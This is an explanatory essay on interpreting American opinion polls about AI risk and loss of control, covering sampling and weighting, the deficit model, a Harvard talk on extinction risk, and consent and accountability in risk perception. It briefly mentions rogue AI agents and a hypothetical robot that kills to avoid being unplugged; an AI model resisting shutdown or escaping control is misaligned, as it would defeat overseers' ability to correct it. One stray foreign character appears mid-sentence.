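# How to read public concern about AI risk and loss of control

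## What the polls ask and who runs them

Public concern about AI risk is the unease people report over what artificial intelligence may do to their work, their society or humanity as a whole. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, in which an organisation questions a few thousand people and estimates from their answers what a whole country thinks. In a typical result from June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). This figure is hard to interpret because someone who picked that answer may have been thinking of a lost job, a machine that nobody can switch off, or just a chatbot that had replaced a human clerk.

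The subject reached national politics in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from late September, opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and a rogue agent does things its operators did not intend. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models had called for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would give China an advantage. Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, had also become an issue in major midterm races. Three of the year's main polls on AI date from that September, so people answered them during this debate.

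### How answers become a percentage

The population for Pew's 52% is all adults in the United States, and the sample is the 3,488 adults it surveyed between 22 and 28 June. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) uses the same survey. Respondents could say they were more concerned than excited (52%), equally concerned and excited (37%), or more excited than concerned (9%). These shares add up to 98% because Pew includes people who skipped the question in the total.

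A question like this, with set answers, is a closed question. Closed questions are quick to ask, their answers are easy to count, and a pollster can repeat them every year. Their weakness is that they offer only answers the pollster thought of in advance, though respondents occasionally give a different one. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous agents doing harm, 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. An open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", lets people reply in their own words, and researchers then sort the replies into groups.

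Pollsters also differ in how they find respondents. Pew uses a probability panel, a standing group of people it recruited at random from the whole population. Park (2026), in *Methodology*, describes the procedure for the panel's October 2026 survey. Pew draws random household addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, mails a letter and an incentive to each, and selects the adult with the next birthday. Of the 5,959 panel members Pew approached in October, 5,273 (88%) answered. The rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who turned down the original invitation or has since dropped out.

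The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also use a probability panel for their joint AP-NORC polls (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Interviewers for Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers instead of using a panel, according to Roser's (2026) comparison of five American surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

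In an opt-in poll, people volunteer, usually online, and the pollster then weights the sample to resemble the population. Roser leaves opt-in polls out of the comparison because they can be badly biased, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, 3% did. Few opt-in results are likely to be that far off, but readers of AI polls should still know which kind of sample was used, and the descriptions do not always make this clear. CBS News (2026) called the sample for its May 2026 poll on AI "nationally representative", but it ran the poll with YouGov, whose panel members sign up online. The phrase therefore refers to the sample's match with the population after weighting, not to how people were recruited.

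Some polls use a hybrid design. The Argument's *How our surveys work* explains that the magazine hires the firm Verasight, which reaches registered voters through random text messages, online targeting and letters to random addresses. Verasight discards responses from anyone who finishes in less than 30% of the median time, reasoning that nobody can read a six-minute survey in one minute.

After the interviews, the pollster weights the sample by comparing it with known facts about the population and giving less weight to people in overrepresented groups. The Argument gives the example of a sample that is 59% female, when women made up 54% of the 2024 electorate. Each woman then counts as 54/59 of a person, about 0.92, and each man as 46/41, about 1.12. If 60% of the women and 50% of the men in this sample call themselves concerned, the raw total is 55.9% and the weighted total is 55.4%.

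Half a point is small, but real polls correct for many traits at once. AP-NORC (2026) weighted its July 2026 poll by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used a similar list that month and added party identification. Pew's October survey deliberately included too many Asian adults and too many people under 30 to get firmer estimates for each group, then weighted both groups back to their true share.

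Large weights can distort a poll's results. The Argument cites a 2016 tracking poll that sometimes gave one participant 30 times the average weight, which greatly inflated Donald Trump's apparent support among black voters. The magazine therefore caps its weights, and in its first survey nobody's weight was above 2.0 or below 0.4. Another problem, particularly for polls about AI, is that none of these pollsters lists an interest in technology among the traits it corrects for. If people who like new gadgets join online panels more readily than others of the same age, education and politics, weighting on those traits won't remove that difference from the published result.

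Pollsters often combine several answers into one published figure. Quinnipiac's headline figure on human survival combines people who are "very concerned" and people who are "somewhat concerned", and the second group is nearly as large as the first.

### Three meanings of "loss of control"

Pollsters, journalists and respondents all talk about control of AI, and they mean at least three different things by it.

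In the system sense, loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asks whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm humans. This is close to loss of control but not the same, because people may still be able to switch off a model that acts on its own.

The institutional sense concerns governments and companies that fail to govern AI, even if each system obeys its operator. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI". A respondent could answer no because employers use obedient programs to screen job applicants unfairly and the regulator does nothing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) includes similar questions about people's confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively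 and in companies to develop it responsibly.

Loss of control in the personal sense means having no say over how others use AI in one's life. Pew asked about this in October 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) lists how much control people have over AI in their lives as one of the survey's subjects. Even in a country with strict AI laws and well-behaved machines, a person could feel powerless if her bank or doctor's office gave her no alternative to AI.

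Some of the most quoted questions do not distinguish between meanings of "human control." AP-NORC asked how important it should be for the US government to keep AI under human control. A respondent who fears a machine that resists shutdown and one who wants a human to decide on his insurance claim will both call this extremely important.

People may not separate the meanings themselves. For its story on the AP-NORC poll, the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His chief concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *Terminator*, a film about murderous robots, and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A closed question would have recorded all of this as a single answer.

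### Worry, likelihood and policy support

Readers can also mistake which state of mind an answer records. Dreksler, Law and colleagues distinguish between what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and how they act in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their database holds about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the questions in its public opinion surveys cover what people think, meaning their knowledge and evaluative beliefs.

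The most important distinction in polls on AI risk is between worry, perceived likelihood and policy support. Worry is a feeling, which Quinnipiac measured in September by asking, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Perceived likelihood is a belief about what will happen. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported the share of registered voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Policy support is a preference about what somebody should do. Quinnipiac measured it by asking whether people supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

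A person's answers about worry, likelihood and policy need not move together. Parents worry about dangers to their children that they know are remote. A person can favour safety standards for AI while thinking a catastrophe improbable, just as people want fire exits in offices where they never expect a fire. Someone may also think disaster likely but oppose a law because they expect it to fail. On human survival, 73% were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, while 27% called extinction likely in The Argument's. The polls also differ in population and wording, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the difference between feeling and belief, but it is a good reason not to substitute one figure for the other.

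Even careful writers treat answers to one poll question as answers to another. Roser quotes Quinnipiac's question on concern in full, gives the 73% result, and then concludes that most Americans "believe there is a risk that AI could threaten the survival of humanity". This is a small inference, because few people worry about something they think impossible, but Quinnipiac did not ask how large a risk people saw. News headlines can go further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, but its headline presents the result as terror. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, refers only to a perceived risk, which its subheading calls "moderate".

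### The main surveys

Whoever pays for a poll can usually decide what it covers. Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder. The Associated Press and NORC funded the June AP-NORC poll (AP-NORC, 2026), and Quinnipiac University pays for its own polls. CBS News and The Argument are news outlets and have an interest in striking results, although a board of experts from both parties reviews The Argument's questions.

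Campaigners commission polls too. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, presents a two-day web-panel survey of 1,007 likely voters. Such sponsorship is a reason to read the questionnaire before the result, though it does not make a figure wrong. The sampling method is also worth checking. Bryson Gillette states that it selected all its respondents at random, but it found them by text message and through a panel, and a random selection from a panel of volunteers is not a random sample of all adults.

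Most of the evidence on American opinion comes from eight surveys by less partisan sponsors. Seven cover adults in general, while The Argument's covers only registered voters, which leaves out non-citizens and other unregistered adults.

| Survey | Field dates | People questioned | Method | Sponsor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | June 2025 | US adults | Probability panel | Pew Charitable Trusts (primary funder) | Park |
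| Pew, February 2026 | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Probability panel | Pew Charitable Trusts (primary funder) | Pew Research Center |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | Telephone, random numbers | Quinnipiac University | Roser |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Online, mixed recruitment | The Argument | Jain |
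| Pew, June 2026 | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Probability panel | Pew Charitable Trusts (primary funder) | Yam and colleagues |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Published 18 September 2026 | US adults | CBS News poll; its May survey on AI used YouGov | CBS News | CBS News |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Probability panel, online and telephone | Associated Press and NORC | Labow |
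| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Telephone, random numbers | Quinnipiac University | Quinnipiac University Poll |

### Four readings of the concern

A well-drawn sample can establish how many people chose an answer, but not what they meant by it. There are four ways to interpret their answers. Two of them may well be true of the same person, but each implies something that researchers can look for.

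- People worry because they do not understand the technology. Scholars call this the deficit model, and it predicts that concern falls as knowledge of AI rises.
- People object that nobody obtained their consent and that nobody identifiable will have to answer for harm and put it right. If so, concern should run highest where people cannot refuse AI or find anyone accountable, and it should ease when they gain a real choice or a responsible party, even if the technology stays the same.
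- People are judging the danger itself. Their concern should then follow the evidence: it should rise after serious incidents, vary with the stakes of each use, and persist among those who know the most about AI.
- Much of the concern comes from the questions. Pollsters would then be collecting many non-attitudes, answers that people make up on the spot, and the totals should swing with small changes of wording while few people mention AI before an interviewer does.

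## Does concern come from not understanding AI?

People who build AI often say the public is concerned because it misunderstands the technology. The academics Johnson and Verdicchio set out this idea in 2017 in *AI Anxiety*, arguing that much of the fear rests on "misunderstanding and confusion about what AI is and can ever be". They were responding to warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others that AI could get out of control, and they traced the fear to three mistakes.

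### Three mistakes about machines

One mistake, which Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness, is to look at a program and forget the people around it. A trading program, for example, can't move any money without a stock exchange, companies behind the shares and investors. They argue that forecasting an AI takeover is like imagining that trading programs would keep the exchange going after the investors and companies had disappeared.

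Another is confusion about autonomy. A person is autonomous because she can decide, choose and act. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense, for machines such as a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a flat, or AlphaGo, a program that made moves in the board game Go that its creators had not expected. Johnson and Verdicchio think that non-experts take the word to mean free will. They think the AI researcher Steve Omohundro makes the same mistake when he imagines a chess robot that kills to avoid being unplugged and robs banks to get money for chess books. They reply that somebody would first have to build a robot that could find a victim and handle a knife.

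The remaining mistake is about how technology develops. People who imagine superintelligent machines overlook the many decisions that would lead to them, about what to fund, what to build and which tasks to hand over. Johnson and Verdicchio say no particular outcome is inevitable, because people make those decisions.

Johnson and Verdicchio make this argument in a comment piece and surveyed nobody, so they could not establish how many ordinary people make these mistakes. Their point about autonomy is also weaker than it looks, because loss of control in the system sense, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, can happen without free will. The system only has to do something its makers did not foresee and be hard or harmful to stop. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that both can happen. They write that "inadequately bounded AI" can escape human control, and that switching it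 off will have worse consequences as people come to depend on it.

They think people should still be anxious, but about those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. If everyone took this advice, a pollster might find just as much concern as before, but about companies and regulators instead of programs.

### The industry's version

Executives made a simpler argument in 2026, blaming the way the industry talks about AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in July that warnings about AI had served their purpose and that it was time for a different conversation. According to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026), he complained that some AI leaders were frightening Americans with predictions about unemployment. In a podcast interview described in Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed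 To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the industry had talked too much about extinction and job losses and had not explained what people stood to gain. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, has a similar complaint, quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits*.

Some journalists agree that people are afraid of the wrong things. Albergotti's *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026) warns that anyone who blindly believes predictions of extinction may miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios points to research suggesting that such losses are much rarer than people think, and partly blames "alarming headlines" for the misperception.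 Axios may be right, but the 27% is weak evidence that people overestimate job losses. Most people know dozens or hundreds of others, so many could know someone who lost a job to AI even if such losses are rare.

People in the AI industry disagree about the causes of public concern. The investor Gavin Baker accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of feeding the American backlash with his warnings. In a reply covered by the Ukrainian news report *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026), Amodei said that he had written about equally on risks and benefits, and that the real trouble was a lack of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry. Both men have a stake in the answer, Amodei because his explanation clears his own warnings of blame.

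The complaints also mix two theories. Schmidt thinks people have heard too little about what AI is good for, while Huang thinks they have heard too many frightening predictions. If Schmidt is right, the people who have heard the least about AI should be the most worried, whereas if Huang is right, it should be those who have heard the most.

### The deficit model and its record

Researchers who study public attitudes to science have argued for decades about the missing-information theory, which they call the deficit model. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, define it as the view that "ignorance, superstition and fear" underlie public resistance to science and technology. Someone who holds this view expects scepticism about nuclear energy, for example, to drop markedly once people understand the science.

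To test the link between knowledge and attitudes, Allum and colleagues collected the raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries, carried out between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included short quizzes, with true-or-false items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. They also measured attitudes, for example by asking whether modern science does more harm than good. For each survey the researchers fitted the same equation:

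attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The number of interest, b₁, measures how much more favourable a knowledgeable person is than a less knowledgeable one of the same gender, age and education. Many surveys covered several kinds of attitude, so the team obtained 499 estimates of b₁, with a weighted average of 0.08.

People whose knowledge is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above average tend to have attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. On an invented attitude scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 1.6 points. The link is real, since chance is very unlikely to produce it across so many surveys, but one could predict very little about a person's attitude from their quiz score alone.

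The link between knowledge and attitudes also varies widely around the average, depending on the subject. General knowledge predicted attitudes to science in general with a coefficient of 0.14, but it had practically no link with attitudes to genetically modified food and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics was a better predictor of attitudes to modified food, with a coefficient of about 0.07 when the model's terms are added up. Allum and colleagues also cite earlier British research on agricultural biotechnology in which high knowledge went with both very positive and very negative views. Learning about a subject may sometimes strengthen people's opinions without making them more positive.

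*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a more recent survey, from 2018: people who knew more about science tended to view it more favourably in all but one of 144 countries. So critics of the deficit model go too far if they say that knowledge makes no difference. But the link is small, and AI is a particular technology, more like genetically modified food than like science as a whole, so general scientific knowledge is unlikely to explain why half a country is uneasy about it.

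### Four ways to know about AI

Researchers who want to repeat the test for AI must first decide what counts as knowing about it. A person might use AI every day, believe she understands it, be able to pass a test on how it works, or have heard the arguments about its dangers. The evidence suggests that people who meet one of these criteria often don't meet the others, so one is not a reliable substitute for another.

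The clearest example is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 adults from July 2026. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right on average and all adults got 48%, about what they would get by guessing at random. The sample was opt-in, so the exact percentages may be off, but recruitment bias is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap between confidence and scores.

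People who use AI heavily may even know less about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested 401 online participants on 17 questions about AI and asked how often they had used various AI tools in the previous six months. Those who scored lower reported more use. This remained true after the researchers allowed for gender, general knowledge and willingness to try new technology. A poll of frequent users is therefore not reliable evidence of whether understanding AI makes people calm or afraid.

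### Do people who use AI worry less?

In the Rutgers survey, daily users of AI were about as worried about it as other people. Half of all adults described themselves as worried, as did 48% of daily users. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, which implies a figure of roughly 51% for everyone else. The change over time doesn't support the deficit model, which attributes concern to a lack of understanding, either. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Other events in that period may have affected these figures, but if familiarity calms people, the effect was too small to prevent an overall rise in anger.

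Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theory more support. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it up to a few times, and heavy users more often. The table gives the percentage in each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

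| Expected negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The top row matches what the deficit model predicts, if use counts as knowledge. Non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect harm to the country, and the 25-point gap is far too wide to be sampling error, even with only 253 non-users. But the three groups gave nearly identical answers on jobs and privacy. Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI overall, but they still expected it to take people's jobs and expose their data.

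The Annenberg and Rutgers results may also look so different because Rutgers asked people whether they were worried, while Annenberg asked them to predict AI's overall effect. A programmer who uses AI all day can be worried about her job and still think the country will benefit overall.

### Why young adults are a poor test

Young adults are a popular counterexample to the deficit model because they use chatbots a lot and think poorly of AI. In Pew Research Center's February survey, reported in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years. Among those aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected harm.

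Chatbot use alone can't explain why people under 30 are so gloomy. People in their thirties and forties used chatbots about as much: 61% used them at all and 34% used them daily, compared with 66% and 31% of people under 30. But only 39% of people in their thirties and forties expected harm to society, which is much closer to the figure for pensioners than to the one for young adults.

Part of the gap between the youngest and the oldest also arises because older people were more often unsure. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% were not sure what AI would do to society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Among those who expected a mainly good or mainly bad effect, 77% of the youngest and 70% of the oldest expected a bad one. The age groups barely differed on whether AI is advancing too quickly, with 61% to 65% of each saying it is.

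The oldest group can even be the most concerned when the question is different. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited. Axios reports that 59% of those aged 65 and over chose concern, compared with 55% of those under 30.

Pew's figures also fit Huang's theory that frightening coverage is to blame. Two-thirds of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of those aged 65 and over, and the under-30s were also the age group most likely to expect harm to society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the opposite pattern. In its figures, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users, and the heavy users were more optimistic. The amount people have heard cannot explain both patterns. Young people's job prospects may matter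 more, since 73% of those under 30 told Pew in June that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and they have the most working years ahead of them.

### What a knowledge test predicts

Tully and colleagues come closer to the question because they measured what people knew about AI instead of how much they used it. Across a comparison of 27 countries and six further studies, they found that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. In four small polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 senior managers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

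In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test, read a sample report written by ChatGPT, and then said how much they would rely on such a program for four writing assignments, from not using it at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students with lower scores were willing to rely on it more. Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems more magical to them. Someone who assumes that judging jokes takes a sense of humour will be amazed by a program that can do it, while someone who knows about pattern matching will be less impressed. Consistent with this, people with low scores more often agreed that AI seems like wizardry, and their greater willingness to use it disappeared or reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

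People can be willing to use AI and still worry about it, so this result does not by itself refute the deficit model. In another study, Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how much they feared, among other things, that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. People who knew less about AI were more afraid. They also thought AI was less capable, but they still wanted to use it more.

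The deficit model correctly predicts that people who know more about AI fear it less, but the difference is small. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test went with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so a person who got five more answers right would be less than half a point less afraid. Johnson and Verdicchio expected people who credit machines with human qualities to be frightened by them, but among the participants in these studies, the same confusion also seems to have made AI more attractive.

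All four fears in that study were about humanity as a whole. Concern about particular uses can follow a different pattern. A review by Dreksler and colleagues, mainly of research from North America and Europe, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30, or about three in ten of the chatbot users in that age group, said that chatbots hurt their own creativity. This may be an example, since only people who have tried chatbots can have this worry about themselves.

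Learning about AI can reduce one concern while increasing another. Suppose 100 people take a library course on how chatbots work. Beforehand, 60 feel a general unease about AI and 20 worry that companies will keep the private things people type into chatbots. Fifteen have both concerns, so 65 people have at least one. The course convinces many people that a chatbot is not plotting anything, but it also explains how much text companies store. Afterwards, 40 people feel the general unease, 50 worry about privacy, and 25 have both concerns, so the number of people with at least one is still 65 (40 + 50 − 25).

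A pollster who asked these people only whether AI concerned them would conclude that the course had no effect. One who asked about general unease would find a 20-point fall and report strong support for the deficit model, while one who asked about privacy would report that the course had made 30 people afraid. Real surveys have mostly asked different people different questions, which is one reason their authors disagree about how knowledge affects concern. The deficit model explains vague or sweeping fears best, and both the fear study and the top row of the Annenberg table support it there. It explains concrete fears, such as those about privacy and jobs, much less well.

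### What comes first

Even where knowledge or use goes with less concern, a single survey can't show that one causes the other. Trying AI may reassure people, but people who dislike or worry about AI may also avoid using it. Something else may also produce both. In the Tully study of past use, for example, men and people who generally welcome new technology scored higher on the AI test. If these people also tend to be relaxed about AI, knowledge will appear to reduce concern when the difference really comes from temperament.

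Statistical controls account only for traits that researchers measured. Allum and colleagues controlled for gender, age and education in all their surveys and still declined to say that knowledge improves attitudes. They wrote only that they had found a persistent link between the two that needed explaining.

Annenberg's two surveys offer some evidence that pessimists may be avoiding AI. Between February–March and June–July, the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month grew from 16% to 21%. The share of non-users who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54%, while it fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Among the public as a whole, it barely moved, from 42% to 39%. We would expect this pattern if some pessimists had stopped using AI and so joined the non-users. The changes within each group are too close to the margin of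 sampling error to prove that this happened. Still, a wider gap between users and non-users need not mean that using AI made anyone less pessimistic.

The best way to find out whether understanding AI changes people's concern would be to teach a randomly chosen group about AI, leave a similar group alone and compare their opinions afterwards. Questioning the same people before and after they learn about AI is also useful, though less conclusive.

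### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that chatbots may understand human values better than earlier AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

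About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Half worked outside universities, split roughly evenly between scientific and other jobs. Another 13 were retired and four were undergraduates. Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, which Kestin and Soares estimated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved more than the average because it can only move a whole range at a time, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice.

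People who had heard less about the arguments beforehand were more likely to raise their estimate. Of the 15 who knew a little, 60% raised it and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard or read a great deal, 22% raised it and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Those who knew a little also became more confident in their answers.

This is the opposite of what a simple deficit model predicts, because people became more worried after learning more about AI. Even before the talk, those who knew the arguments well were no less worried than the newcomers. A defender of the model could fairly reply that spending an hour with a persuasive author is not the same as learning how AI works. Someone who has heard the argument that AI could cause extinction knows more about that argument but may still fail Tully's test. The experts became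 slightly less worried, which would fit this reply, but there were only two of them, and the の change would fit equally well if they had already heard all the arguments.

The audience was also unusual, since people who attend an evening talk about a book with that title probably take the subject seriously. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. In 2023, AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability gave a median of 5%. Sceptics might have changed their views less, or in the other direction.

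The study would have other weaknesses even with a better audience. Half of the people in the room are missing from the matched results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less inclined to fill in a second survey. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. No comparison group heard a different talk, or an equally able speaker making the opposite case, so the results cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the occasion. The second survey took place on the same evening, so it could not show whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

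## Is the concern about consent, accountability and control?

People can understand a technology and still object to it because nobody asked them, or because nobody will have to put things right if it fails. Someone who knows how a waste incinerator works may still fight the council's plan to build one at the end of her street. If concern about AI is like this, it is about how companies and governments introduce the technology and who controls it, and explaining the technology better will not make the concern go away. This idea comes from older arguments about nuclear power and other industrial hazards.

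### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the dollar value of the benefits. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. For example, if they tolerate a sport that kills one participant per million hours, they will tolerate an equally valuable imposed hazard only if it kills about one person per billion hours.

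Starr explained that a skier weighs the danger by her own values and can quit after a bad fall, whereas someone who lives near a power station depends on a decision that other people made by their own standards and that the resident can't easily reverse.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a comment on Starr's calculations, distinguishes between surveying people to find out which risks they accept and inferring this from recorded statistics. Starr used statistics, so he had to assume that a society has accepted the risks it lives with. That assumption weakens his method, since people may live beside a polluting factory because they can't afford to move.

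In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which he and his colleagues had asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Most of the characteristics fell into two groups, "dread" and "unknown". Hazards that scored high on dread felt uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and had risks and benefits that fell on different people. Those that scored high on "unknown" were new or invisible, or did their damage years later. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts, by contrast, mostly judged a hazard by how many people it killed each year.

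Slovic's findings make it plausible that people care about control for its own sake. But they also show that hazards people can't refuse are often ones they can't control and ones that could kill thousands. Polls have trouble proving that control itself matters, because someone who calls AI frightening may be reacting to any of these features.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists first told farmers there was nothing to worry about. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area and said the ban would last three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, and some British farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

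The scientists had expected the caesium to become locked in the soil, as it does in lowland clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, plants could still take it up, so the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also ignored the farmers' advice about a field experiment. *Woolly thinking in the field*, in Times Higher Education, reports that they did not understand that sheep in a fenced plot behave very differently from sheep on an open hill.

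The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and argues in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that whether people accept scientific advice depends mainly on how much they trust the institutions that give it. The farmers were distrustful because they had watched experts make confident predictions that failed, and because they lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and officials had said little about it. They would have done badly in a quiz on the chemistry of caesium, and a supporter of the deficit model would have blamed their distrust on that, but they knew more than the scientists about how sheep behave.

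The *Times Higher Education* article, a critical review of the book that contains Wynne's study, calls it "hardly surprising" that local people in the book's case studies had great trouble understanding science and were suspicious of experts. Both accounts may be accurate, since a farmer can misunderstand radiation and still be right that officials have misled him. Wynne studied one community in unusual circumstances, so his case shows that distrust can come from experience, but not how often it does.

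### What would count as evidence

If people object more to the same use of AI when they can't refuse it, that would be the best evidence that they care about consent. Answers such as "my employer makes me use it" or "nobody asked before copying my photos" would also be evidence. Answers such as "AI is dangerous" would not, because people can say the same about things they chose.

People would suggest that their concern is about accountability if they said that nobody has to answer for an AI system's mistakes, or that they would accept a use of AI if they could appeal to someone with the power to correct it. Distrust of companies is weaker evidence, because a customer may distrust an airline and still know whom to sue.

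People who worry about losing agency, as distinct from consent or accountability, say that AI weakens their ability to think, decide or act for themselves. This can happen even to someone who freely chose a chatbot from a company that pays for every error, so stronger rights to refuse or complain would not necessarily help her.

### Having a say over AI

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 Americans how much control they thought they had in whether AI is used in their lives. Only 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, 30% said some, and 57% said not too much or none. When asked how they felt about their control over the way AI is used in their lives, 61% wanted more, 17% were comfortable with what they had, and 21% were not sure.

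The question about whether AI enters people's lives comes closer to being about consent, since people who have no control over whether it does can't refuse. The adults who feel they have little control may not be the same ones who want more. From these totals alone, the share in both groups could be anywhere from 18% to 57% of adults.

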